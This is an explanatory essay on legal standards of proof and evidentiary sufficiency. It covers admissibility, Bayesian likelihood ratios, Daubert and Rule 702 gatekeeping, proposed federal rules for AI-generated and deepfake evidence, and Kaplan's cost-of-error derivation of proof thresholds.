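# Threshold and graded standards of sufficient evidence in courts, drug approval and AI safety cases

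## What it means for evidence to be good enough

A standard of proof is the level of support a claim must reach before a decision-maker may act on it. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Drug regulators approve a medicine once its maker has shown that it works, by convention in two separate trials. Some AI developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Decision-makers in all three fields must turn evidence that supports a claim to varying degrees into a mostly yes-or-no decision. Lawyers have developed the fullest vocabulary for doing this, and much of it applies in the other two fields.

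Some of these decisions cannot wait for certainty. In December 1975 the Texas authorities arrested Frank O'Neal Addington on a charge of threatening to assault his mother, and she asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Texas courts had already committed him three times indefinitely and seven times temporarily. At trial, two psychiatrists testified that he suffered from psychotic schizophrenia and was probably dangerous to himself and to others. Addington conceded the illness but disputed the danger. The jury committed him, though nobody could know what he would do if he went free. Putting off the decision would still have meant either keeping him in the hospital or sending him home in the meantime.

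Addington appealed because the trial judge had asked the jury for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence rather than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, doubted that a state could ever meet the criminal standard in showing that a person was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, because psychiatric diagnosis rests so heavily on a clinician's impressions. He also thought the ordinary civil standard too low for a decision that takes away a person's liberty. The US Supreme Court chose a standard between the two. Its ruling determined how strong the psychiatrists' evidence had to be, without changing how strong that evidence was.

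### Admissibility, strength and sufficiency

People often mix up three questions when they talk about "good evidence". Admissibility is whether a court may consider an item of evidence at all. Strength is how much the evidence as a whole supports the claim. Sufficiency is whether that support is enough for the decision at hand.

American federal courts set a low initial bar for admitting evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), an item is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The committee that proposed the rule thought any stricter demand unworkable, and quoted McCormick's treatise on evidence: "A brick is not a wall." Official commentary from the Hawaii State Legislature on that state's version of the rule extends the image, describing sufficiency as a test of the wall once all the bricks are in place. A judge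 who required each item to prove the case by itself would exclude evidence that could help prove it in combination with other items. A judge may still exclude a relevant item if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger of prejudicing or misleading the jury, or of wasting time. Courts also generally refuse hearsay, which is testimony about what an absent person said, although people rely on it in everyday life, and they apply separate tests to expert witnesses.

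Admitting a piece of evidence does not determine how much weight it gets. In an example from the law-school handout *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a jury hears an eyewitness but gives the testimony no weight because it thinks the witness is lying. The strength of each piece of evidence also depends on the other evidence, so counting the pieces does not show how strong they are together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes a husband with a history of beating his wife. If she died falling down an escalator while shopping, his history is almost no help in deciding what caused her death. If she died of injuries at home, and the dispute is over whether she fell or he struck her, the same history matters a good deal.

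Suppose a tenant falls down a staircase and sues the landlord, alleging that bad lighting caused the fall. Pardo (2023), in *What Makes Evidence Sufficient?*, points out that her evidence might be insufficient even if she persuades the jury, and sufficient even if she loses. The verdict only establishes what those particular jurors concluded. Judging sufficiency requires an evaluation of the evidence, which American judges make by asking whether a reasonable jury *could* find for her under the applicable standard. They can use the answer to end a case before trial or to overturn a verdict after it. Pardo finds their reasoning about sufficiency "frustratingly opaque", and some of the scholars he responds to think the hypothetical reasonable jury is a fiction that hides the judge's own opinion of the evidence.

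### The burden of proof and the three standards

Courts must reach a decision even when the evidence leaves a question open, so the law places the burden of proof on one party. That party must meet the standard of proof or lose. Prosecutors carry the burden in criminal trials, and whoever is making the claim usually carries it in civil suits.

In the English case *In re B (Children)*, a judge deciding whether to allow a local authority to intervene in a family could not say whether alleged sexual abuse had happened. On appeal, Lord Hoffmann (2008) described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". A court may not find that something might have happened. If the party with the burden of proof fails to discharge it, the value is 0 and the court treats the event as not having happened. Baroness Hale, in the same case, explained that if a court could act whenever it was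 unable to rule out abuse, the parent would in effect have to prove innocence. She added that judges can generally decide what happened without relying on the burden of proof.

American courts use three main standards of proof. The lowest, preponderance of the evidence, requires that the claim be more likely true than not. It is the normal standard in disputes over money, where the two sides share the risk of error about equally, as Chief Justice Burger wrote in Addington v. Texas. English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities, and their civil courts use no other standard.

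Clear and convincing evidence is the middle standard. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's model jury instruction, *1.7 Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence*, requires evidence that leaves jurors with a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable". Courts apply this standard when a civil case threatens more than a person's money, such as a fraud claim or a proceeding to deport someone or revoke their citizenship. Since 1979, states have had to meet at least this standard to commit a person indefinitely to a psychiatric hospital.

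Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the criminal standard. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) traces its use in the United States back at least to the country's early years. The comment to the Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt—Defined* notes that the Constitution does not require any particular wording when courts explain the standard to a jury. Courts have declined to attach a number to it, but academic writers who need one usually assume 0.9 or 0.95. The standard does not require proof beyond all doubt, which Burger thought no state could be expected to supply.

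Burger knew of no studies that directly addressed how much the wording of a standard changes what juries do. He would assume only that people understand the difference between the lowest and highest standards better than they understand where the middle one lies.

### Two kinds of error, and a worked example

Any standard of evidence short of certainty allows mistakes. A false positive is accepting a false claim, as when a court commits a man who is no danger to anyone or a regulator approves a useless drug. A false negative is rejecting a true claim, as when a court releases a man who goes on to hurt somebody or a regulator turns down a drug that works. The number of each depends on how high the standard is, how strong the evidence is, and how many of the claims were true to begin with.

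The legal scholar Richard Lempert used blood types to show how the strength of evidence can be measured, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Whoever committed a crime left blood at the scene, and the defendant has the same blood type. If the defendant is guilty, the probability of a match is 1. If the defendant is innocent, it is the share of the suspect population with that type, say 0.5. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2. If only a quarter of the suspect population had that type, the ratio would be 4.

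Calculating the probability that the defendant did it requires both the likelihood ratio and the prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before this evidence came in. Suppose 120 such cases reach the courts and the defendant is the culprit in 40 of them, so the prior probability is one in three. With the rarer blood type, all 40 culprits match, and so do 20 of the 80 innocent defendants. Of the 60 defendants who match, 40 did it, a probability of two in three. The table compares this case with two variations.

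| Culprits among 120 defendants | Share of innocent people with the type | Likelihood ratio | Culprits who match | Innocent people who match | Probability of guilt after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | one half | 2 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 | one quarter | 4 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 20 | one quarter | 4 | 20 | 25 | 44% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 4, for example, turns odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 2 to 1, which is the 67% probability in the middle row.

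Suppose a civil court takes "more likely than not" to mean a probability above 50%. A match on the common blood type then leaves the probability at exactly 50%, and the claimant, who has the burden of proof, loses. With a match on the rarer type, the claimant wins if a third of defendants are culprits but loses if only a sixth are, though the blood evidence is identical. For this reason, some writers prefer to measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it changes the probability. By that measure, the match adds 33 percentage points in the middle row and 28 in the bottom row, while the likelihood ratio is 4 in both.

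The middle row also shows that raising the bar only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A court that finds against everyone with a probability above 50% catches all 40 culprits but wrongs 20 innocent people. A court that requires 95% finds against nobody, so it wrongs no one but lets all 40 culprits go. To reduce both kinds of error, the court needs better evidence. If just one innocent person in a hundred shared the blood type, the probability after a match would be about 98%, and even the stricter court could find against those who match.

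Such figures are seldom available in real cases. Even for blood types, somebody has to decide who the "suspect population" is, and the figures may differ depending on whether it is the country, the street or, for a crime in a prison, the inmates. The likelihood ratio is also an incomplete account of relevance. Ronald Allen, a critic of the mathematical approach, imagines a defendant who drove to a certain town. The prosecution says he went there to commit a murder, and he says he went to visit his mother. The drive fits both stories equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1, yet any court would hear evidence about it. Many philosophers also deny that a high probability is enough for legal proof.

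### Where a standard can have degrees

A threshold standard is a rule under which evidence either passes or fails. A graded standard allows for degrees in the description of the evidence, the strength of evidence required, or the size of the consequence.

Evidence can be described by degree, for example by reporting a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of recording only that an item is relevant. The threshold can also vary, as it does for predictions in English child-protection law. Past events must be proved on the balance of probabilities, but the UK Supreme Court held in *In re S-B (Children)* (2009) that the likelihood of future harm need only be enough to justify preventive action, which depends on how grave the harm would be. A court can therefore intervene on a smaller chance that a child will be killed than that the child will miss school. Consequences can be graded too. Texas could commit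 Addington either temporarily or indefinitely. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Ross raises the possibility, without advocating it, of criminal courts with more than two verdicts, each with its own severity of sentence or its own rights to appeal and parole.

A court can weigh evidence by degree and still apply a fixed threshold, as English family judges routinely do. In *Barnsley Metropolitan Borough Council v The Mother & Ors*, Marson (2025) had to decide whether two girls, aged nine and six, were living with abusive parents. The case began with an incident in which their adult sister injured her ear. The council relied on what the sister had allegedly told hospital staff that night, but she and her parents denied any pattern of abuse. Marson's statement of the principles included that a judge must consider each piece of evidence in the light of the rest, may take account of how common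 or rare such events are, and should remember that a witness who lies about one thing, perhaps from shame or panic, has not necessarily lied about everything. These principles affect how much weight the evidence gets, but the standard of proof remains the balance of probabilities however serious the allegation or its consequences. One of the earlier judgments he relied on gives the example of a man's presence in a London street, which needs the same proof whether it bears on a parking ticket or on a murder in Paris that day.

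Three views of sufficient evidence draw on these distinctions. On the threshold view, a claim counts as established if and only if the evidence meets a standard fixed in advance for that class of decision. How far the evidence exceeds the standard or falls short of it makes no difference.

On the continuous-degree view, evidence can support a claim anywhere from barely to almost conclusively, and assessors should report how strong the support is, not just whether the evidence passes or fails. How far people act on the claim can then depend on the strength of that support.

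In practice-oriented accounts, whether evidence is good enough depends on the decision it informs and the setting where people use it. For example, the same testimony may be good enough to open an investigation but not to convict someone.

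## Deciding which evidence a court may hear

American federal courts readily admit most relevant evidence, but expert testimony must meet a stricter test. Jurors can judge whether an eyewitness stood close enough to see a face, but few can tell whether a study of mice supports a conclusion about a man's lung cancer. The judge therefore examines the expert's reasoning before the jury hears it, a task lawyers call gatekeeping. Excluding an expert often ends a lawsuit, because a claimant who says a chemical made her ill can seldom prove it without expert testimony.

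### From general acceptance to the judge's own finding

For much of the twentieth century, judges relied on scientists to assess whether a technique was reliable. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of a lie-detector test because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Courts across the country adopted this standard. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science for federal judges, likens the standard to counting heads in the relevant field.

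The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975 without mentioning general acceptance, and it took the Supreme Court until *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) to settle whether the test had survived. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical structure and on a reanalysis of earlier epidemiological studies. The trial judge excluded them because scientists did not generally accept these as ways of establishing a cause. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test, but it also made the judge responsible for finding that scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested five things to consider:

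- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards exist to control how people use it
- how widely scientists accept it

None of the five factors is decisive, and judges may consider others. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, complained that the decision required judges to become amateur scientists. When the case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the court still excluded the plaintiffs' experts under the new test, noting that they had researched whether Bendectin causes birth defects solely for the litigation and had not explained their methods.

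Under *Daubert*, judges were to examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) made that distinction less clear. Robert Joiner, an electrician, had small-cell lung cancer and blamed his exposure to PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. His experts cited real studies, and reviewing studies is a respectable method. The Supreme Court still upheld the exclusion of their testimony because the "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion was too wide, and only the experts' word connected the two. It also held that appeals courts may overturn a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion.

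*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who are not scientists. A tire examiner planned to testify that a blown tire was defective. He had devised four signs of underinflation, found some of them on the tire, and discounted them. The Court upheld his exclusion and said experts must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary work. Judges may adapt the Daubert factors to the field. Even for a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff, a judge might usefully ask whether other testers would accept the way the witness prepared.

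### Ruling on an expert, requirement by requirement

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the substance of these decisions. A judge has to make findings under it only if the opposing party objects to an expert's testimony. The party offering the expert must then show that the testimony more likely than not meets each disputed requirement.

The witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Courts apply this requirement generously. In one kidnapping case that the National Academies describe, an engineer with nearly three decades at Ford identified the make, model and year of the kidnapper's vehicle from surveillance video. Under Rule 702(a), the testimony must also help the jury. In the trial of a doctor's practice accused of selling painkiller prescriptions, a pain specialist's testimony met this test because he could explain how its clinics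 differed from ordinary ones, even though he could not say that any particular prescription was illegitimate.

Rule 702(b) requires expert testimony to be based on "sufficient facts or data". In one case, a man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, said he had inhaled fibers from his father's work clothes as a child. His two experts assumed the exposure was significant, but neither had any information about how much asbestos the father had encountered at work. The Ninth Circuit found this an insufficient basis for their testimony. Experts may still rely on material the jury could not hear directly, such as another doctor's report, if specialists in their field reasonably do so.

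Rule 702(c) concerns the reliability of the method, which judges usually assess using the Daubert factors. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the police had found a gun with several people's DNA on its handle. The computer program STRmix produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of the defendant having contributed to the DNA. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, and the Sixth Circuit reversed. Researchers had tested STRmix on mixtures made in the laboratory and published more than 50 peer-reviewed articles about it. It had correctly excluded people who had not contributed to a sample 99.1% of the time. Forensic laboratories had standards for using such software, and the FBI used STRmix.

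Rule 702(d) requires that the opinion reflect a reliable application of the method to the case. A worker who helped clean up the Deepwater Horizon oil spill offered an expert who cited studies of respiratory harm from the same contaminants. The expert could not say how long the man had spent scooping up oil or how his protective equipment affected his exposure, and the studies did not show that the contaminants caused his particular illnesses. The Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion of the expert's testimony. An expert can also fail this requirement by claiming too much, for example by giving a phone's exact location when the technology can only place it within a general area.

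A judge may not use any of these requirements to exclude an opinion simply because it is wrong. In a case about a burned-down cabin, the trial judge rejected a fire investigator's theory partly because eyewitnesses contradicted it. The Ninth Circuit reversed because choosing between the expert and the eyewitnesses was the jury's job.

### Two standards for preliminary facts

The judge applies the same "more likely than not" standard that decides most civil suits, but to a different claim. In a case like Daubert, the judge asks whether the expert's method is probably reliable, and the jury later asks whether the drug probably caused the harm. The evidence of reliability varies in strength, but the judge must either admit the testimony or exclude it. If a judge could put a number on the probability that a method is reliable, an expert at 51% would testify and an expert at 49% would not, and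 the jury would not learn how close either ruling had been.

Under Rule 104(a), judges decide whether evidence is admissible, but the rule's text does not state a standard of proof. The Supreme Court adopted the more-likely-than-not standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). That was a criminal case, so a prosecutor also has to meet only this standard when showing that an expert is reliable, even though the jury must be convinced of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

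Rule 104(b) sets a lower bar for evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) gives the example of a remark offered to show a listener's state of mind, which is relevant only if the listener heard it. The trial judge only has to decide whether a jury could reasonably find that the listener did. Suppose one witness places the listener in the room, but the trial judge doubts the witness and thinks there is a 30% chance that the listener heard the remark. The judge should admit the remark under Rule 104(b), because a reasonable jury might believe the witness. If the question fell under Rule 104(a), the judge would have to exclude it.

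### Whether a weak factual basis is for the judge or the jury

For decades, many federal courts applied something like the lower standard to experts. They said that the factual basis of an expert's opinion affects the weight a jury should give it, not its admissibility. The Fifth Circuit took this position in 1987 and the Eighth Circuit in 1988, and both kept repeating it after a 2000 amendment to Rule 702 made "sufficient facts or data" a condition of admission.

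They could cite Daubert, which recommended cross-examination and contrary evidence as the way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". There is a respectable argument for this approach, since lawyers can expose a thin factual basis more easily than a flawed statistical method, and jurors can understand the problem once they hear it. But Daubert's remark concerns evidence that has already passed the judge's test, so it doesn't justify skipping the test.

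The 2023 amendment began with a separate concern about forensic science. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) is an account by the longtime reporter, or chief drafter, of the federal committee on evidence rules. In 2016 Eric Lander, who was helping lead a review of forensic science by the president's scientific advisers, called to ask whether the committee could set standards for forensic testimony. A symposium the next year convinced Capra that almost all forensic disciplines depended on subjective judgment and had no known error rate, and that their experts routinely overstated their conclusions. Around the same time, a law review article pointed out that courts were treating two of Rule 702's requirements, sufficient facts and reliable application, as questions for the jury.

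Capra drafted an explicit ban on overstatement. In a case digest he gave the committee, he had found forensic overstatement in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban. Other members feared endless quarrels over wording, such as whether an accident investigator could say that a driver had "definitely" left his lane. The committee settled for a small change to Rule 702(d), which directs attention to whether the expert's opinion goes further than the method allows. An official note explains that forensic experts who use subjective methods should not claim to be 100% certain.

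The committee also wrote the standard of proof into the rule. Since December 1, 2023, the party offering an expert must demonstrate "to the court" that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. Some criticisms still affect only how much weight the jury gives the testimony. If an expert has read enough studies to support an opinion, the judge should not exclude the opinion because the expert missed one, though the other side can raise the omission before the jury.

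Trial judges responded unevenly, and some in the Eighth Circuit kept favoring admission because their appeals court had told them to. By the summer of 2025, several appeals courts had changed direction. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025) reviews their decisions. The Federal Circuit threw out a verdict of more than $20 million in *EcoFactor v. Google* because the trial judge had admitted an expert's testimony without checking that it rested on adequate facts. In *Engilis v. Monsanto*, the Ninth Circuit said there is no presumption in favor of admitting expert testimony, although it had earlier spoken of a "liberal thrust". The Fifth and Eighth Circuits also now accept that a judge may exclude an opinion that lacks a factual basis.

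The Fourth Circuit, by contrast, reversed a judge who had excluded an expert for an inadequate basis. Its opinion in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide* quoted the old formula about weight over its chief judge's dissent. Trial judges in Maryland and South Carolina soon followed it, while the losing side asked the full court to rehear the case. Mickus is an advocate in this dispute. He co-chairs the Rule 702 committee at Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers. Even by his account, most of the courts that changed their approach did not expressly overrule their earlier decisions. The amended text supports his reading of who decides, but it leaves judges to decide how much data is sufficient.

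### Whether judges can apply the factors

Giving judges this job makes sense only if they can evaluate scientific work. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 state trial judges, sampled at random to represent the whole country. About nine in ten approved of the gatekeeping role. The researchers also asked the judges how they would use the Daubert factors and assessed from the answers whether they understood the concepts. Most understood peer review and general acceptance. Only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability (whether a test could show a theory to be wrong), and about as few understood error rates.

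The judges answered interview questions without the briefs and opposing experts they would have in a real dispute, so they may perform better in court than the survey suggests. The survey is also a quarter of a century old. An experiment in *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) came closer to an actual ruling. Florida judges read a summary of a workplace harassment case in which an expert proposed to describe a psychological study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to whether the judges would admit the study.

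Judges became stricter after Daubert. In a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, Krafka and colleagues (2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998. The share who had admitted all the expert testimony offered in their most recent civil trial with experts fell from 75% to 59%. The legal test may not have been the cause. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) reasoned that if Daubert were stricter than Frye, defendants sued in Frye states would be more eager to move their cases to federal court, where Daubert applies. They found no significant change in how often defendants did this when a state switched to Daubert. Judges seem to have grown more suspicious of experts in general, but not necessarily better at telling good science from bad.

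### Excluding evidence one item at a time

In *Proving Causation* (2008), the philosopher Susan Haack argues that several pieces of scientific evidence can together support a causal claim better than any of them does alone. Animal experiments, studies of exposed workers and knowledge of how a chemical damages cells may each leave the claim doubtful, but if they fit together, each can fill gaps in the others. Haack therefore objects to judges examining each piece separately and discarding it as inadequate, because they never consider the combined evidence.

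A judge who assesses each line of evidence separately can exclude evidence that would be sufficient in combination. Suppose the probability that a chemical causes a disease starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Three independent lines of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that each is twice as probable if the chemical causes the disease as if it does not. Any one of them alone raises the probability to only 33%, so a judge who required each to show that causation was more likely than not would reject all three. Together they multiply the odds by 8, to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

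Defenders of strict gatekeeping reply that adding up unreliable evidence does not make it reliable. The Tenth Circuit took this view in *Hollander v. Sandoz* (2002), when it upheld the exclusion of experts who blamed a woman's stroke on a drug for suppressing lactation. The arithmetic also supports this reply. A study so badly designed that it was equally likely to produce its result whether or not the claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so three such studies leave the odds unchanged. One also cannot simply multiply the ratios for three studies that depend on the same faulty measurements. If the second and third merely repeat the first, the probability stays at 33%.

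Joiner's evidence included studies of mice and of people. Infant mice exposed to PCBs had developed a different cancer from his, and nobody had reproduced the result in adult mice or another species. Of the four studies of people, two found no statistically significant connection between PCBs and cancer, and one did not mention PCBs. The fourth found a significant connection, but its subjects had also been exposed to other carcinogens. Justice Stevens, dissenting on this point, accused the majority of judging the studies one by one when the experts had relied on all of them together, along with an interview with Joiner and his medical records.

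His criticism has some merit, because a study can fall short of statistical significance and still count slightly in favor of a connection. But the study that did not mention PCBs could add almost nothing to a case about PCBs, even combined with the others. The majority also faulted the experts for not explaining how they got from these studies to their conclusion, and Haack's argument does not remove the need for that explanation.

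*Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011) suits her argument better. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, developed a rare form of leukemia after working with products containing benzene. Scientists already accepted that benzene could cause the broader group of leukemias to which his belonged, but his form was too rare for studies of exposed workers to settle whether benzene could cause it. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, argued that it could, combining the accepted link with evidence about how those leukemias originate and how benzene damages chromosomes. The trial judge found each part of the argument inadequate and excluded Smith's testimony. The First Circuit reversed, holding that the judge had wrongly treated each part as if it had to prove the conclusion by itself.

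The ruling allowed Smith's opinion into evidence, but Milward did not win the case. Smith had addressed only whether benzene can cause this type of leukemia. Milward also had to prove that benzene had caused his own leukemia, and the trial judge excluded his expert on that point. The First Circuit upheld the exclusion in 2016.

Haack is right about weak but informative evidence, though her critics are right when the evidence is uninformative. Rule 702 is consistent with both points because it requires the expert's opinion to have a sufficient basis but does not require each study to prove the claim. Judges can examine each study for flaws and then ask whether the expert has explained what the studies show together. The expert must also address contrary evidence. In 2024 the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert on a diabetes drug who had relied on a single study and ignored contrary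 ones without good reason.

### Proposed rules for machine output and preliminary facts

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, and a computer program is not a witness. A judge can examine an expert's use of an AI system to reach an opinion. It is less clear that the rule applies when a police officer who only ran the software presents a facial recognition result. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have required a party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a human witness.

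The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the rule would cover routine material such as surveillance footage and location data. Other critics worried that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. Some commenters, according to Furman, thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union thought the problem was already arising, particularly in criminal cases.

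In May 2026 the evidence committee decided not to advance the rule, and the committee above it agreed in June. A redraft covers only "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should exclude the result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert could overcome this problem by describing the system's training and showing that its error rate is low.

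The committee also has a draft rule in reserve for deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images that are hard to detect). The rule would use both standards for preliminary facts. A party alleging a fake would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated, and the party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

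Experts discussed both drafts with the committee in Boston on October 15, 2026. They struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, and the committee appeared split over deepfakes, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported on November 3, in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, that officials were moving toward shelving the project.

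The committee agreed more easily on changes to Rule 104, voting unanimously to seek comments on an amendment. It would write the "more likely than not" standard into Rule 104(a), so that courts could no longer overlook it as they had with experts. It would also end the special category of evidence whose relevance depends on another fact. Furman explains that all relevance depends on some condition, and that the present wording, read literally, sets a higher standard for ordinary relevance than for the conditional kind. Judges would instead ask whether a jury could reasonably find that an item of evidence changes the probability of a fact that matters to the case. The public has until February 15, 2027, to comment, according to the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*.

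## Setting the standard of proof from the costs of error

Once a court has admitted the evidence, it must decide how much support is enough to act on. American judges usually do this by comparing how bad each possible mistake would be. In 1970 Justice Harlan, agreeing with the Supreme Court's decision in In re Winship, wrote that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The law professor John Kaplan had already expressed this comparison as a formula in 1968, using decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain.

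### Deriving the threshold

Kaplan's jurors choose the verdict with the lower expected cost, which is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. "Cost" covers anything bad about a mistake, including its injustice, so the formula doesn't require any particular moral theory, only that both kinds of mistake be measured on one scale. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* give the result.

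Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty. A court that acquits makes a mistake with probability p, and a court that convicts makes one with probability 1 − p. Convicting therefore has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrongful conviction < p × cost of a wrongful acquittal.

Let r be the cost of wrongly failing to act divided by the cost of wrongly acting. In a criminal trial, that is the cost of a wrongful acquittal divided by the cost of a wrongful conviction. Dividing both sides by the cost of a wrongful conviction gives 1 − p < pr, which rearranges to

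p > 1 / (1 + r).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the usual reading of the civil standard. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, r is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Suppose a wrongful acquittal does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful conviction does 10. At a 90% probability of guilt, the expected harm is 0.9 from acquitting and 1 from convicting (a 10% chance of 10 units), so the court should acquit. At 92%, the expected harm is 0.92 from acquitting and 0.8 from convicting, so it should convict.

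| Cost of wrongly acting, compared with wrongly failing to act | r | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 9 | 10% |
| Equally bad | 1 | 50% |
| Three times as bad | 1/3 | 75% |
| Ten times as bad | 1/10 | 91% |
| 19 times as bad | 1/19 | 95% |
| 99 times as bad | 1/99 | 99% |

The top row fits a doctor who starts a cheap, safe treatment because there is a one-in-ten chance that the patient has a deadly infection. English family courts reason similarly about future harm to children.

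The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* warns against reading Blackstone's ratio as a forecast that courts will wrongly acquit ten people for every one they wrongly convict, because the number of each mistake depends on the strength of the cases as well as the threshold. Suppose a court with a threshold of 91% tries 100 people who are each 95% likely to be guilty. It convicts them all, and about five are innocent. If they are each 85% likely to be guilty, it acquits them all, and about 85 are guilty. A threshold of 50% always produces the fewest mistakes in total, so a criminal court with a higher threshold accepts more mistakes overall to avoid wrongful convictions, which are worse than wrongful acquittals.

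Kaplan counted only the costs of mistakes. Several critics objected that correct verdicts have value too, and that convicting a guilty person may be worth more than acquitting an innocent one. If a wrongful conviction costs 10, a wrongful acquittal costs 1, and a correct conviction brings a benefit of 1, the threshold falls from 91% to 83%. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends Kaplan's simpler version, arguing that a judge should aim only to give people what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. On that view both kinds of correct verdict are perfectly just, so neither gets extra value. His defense will persuade only people who agree that judges should ignore the benefits of locking up dangerous offenders. The formula also relies on the disputed idea that a high probability is enough for a verdict.

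### Why the bar does not slide

Kaplan accepted that the required probability "will vary with the crime for which the defendant is being tried", and even with the defendant. Günther shows how this could work using Dutch criminal sentences. He counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. A thirty-year sentence for murder makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which gives a threshold of 91%. For shoplifting, the maximum sentence of four years and a fine of €27,500 makes a wrongful conviction about 1.35 times as bad, which gives a threshold of 57%.

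Günther offers these figures only as a proof of concept, and they depend heavily on his choice of unit. If each year counted as a unit, the same method would require about 97% for murder and 80% for shoplifting. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that higher stakes do not automatically raise the standard of proof, because multiplying the costs of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal by the same number leaves the balance between them unchanged. A wrongful murder conviction is worse than a wrongful theft conviction, but releasing a murderer is also worse than releasing a thief. Günther avoids this result by holding the cost of a wrongful acquittal constant, since an acquittal punishes nobody.

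The philosopher Larry Laudan reached a different conclusion by counting the later victims of guilty people whom courts release. He argued that Americans are much more likely to suffer violence from a repeat offender than to be wrongly convicted, and at one point suggested a criminal standard of about 65%. By Kaplan's formula, that standard implies that a wrongful conviction is less than twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Ross notes that other scholars have sharply criticized Laudan's statistics, and that his argument supports a lower standard only for crimes whose perpetrators often reoffend. The argument could also require courts to imprison people on mere suspicion if crime became bad enough, which Ross finds unacceptable.

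Courts adjust the standard of proof to the stakes, but they do so for whole classes of case and choose from a short list of standards. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a New York law that let judges end parents' rights to their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The majority compared the two possible errors. Wrongly ending a parent's rights would separate parent and child permanently, while wrongly preserving them would keep the child in foster care or an institution, with adoption still possible later. The majority therefore required clear and convincing evidence. The dissenters used the same method but thought New York had balanced the interests properly.

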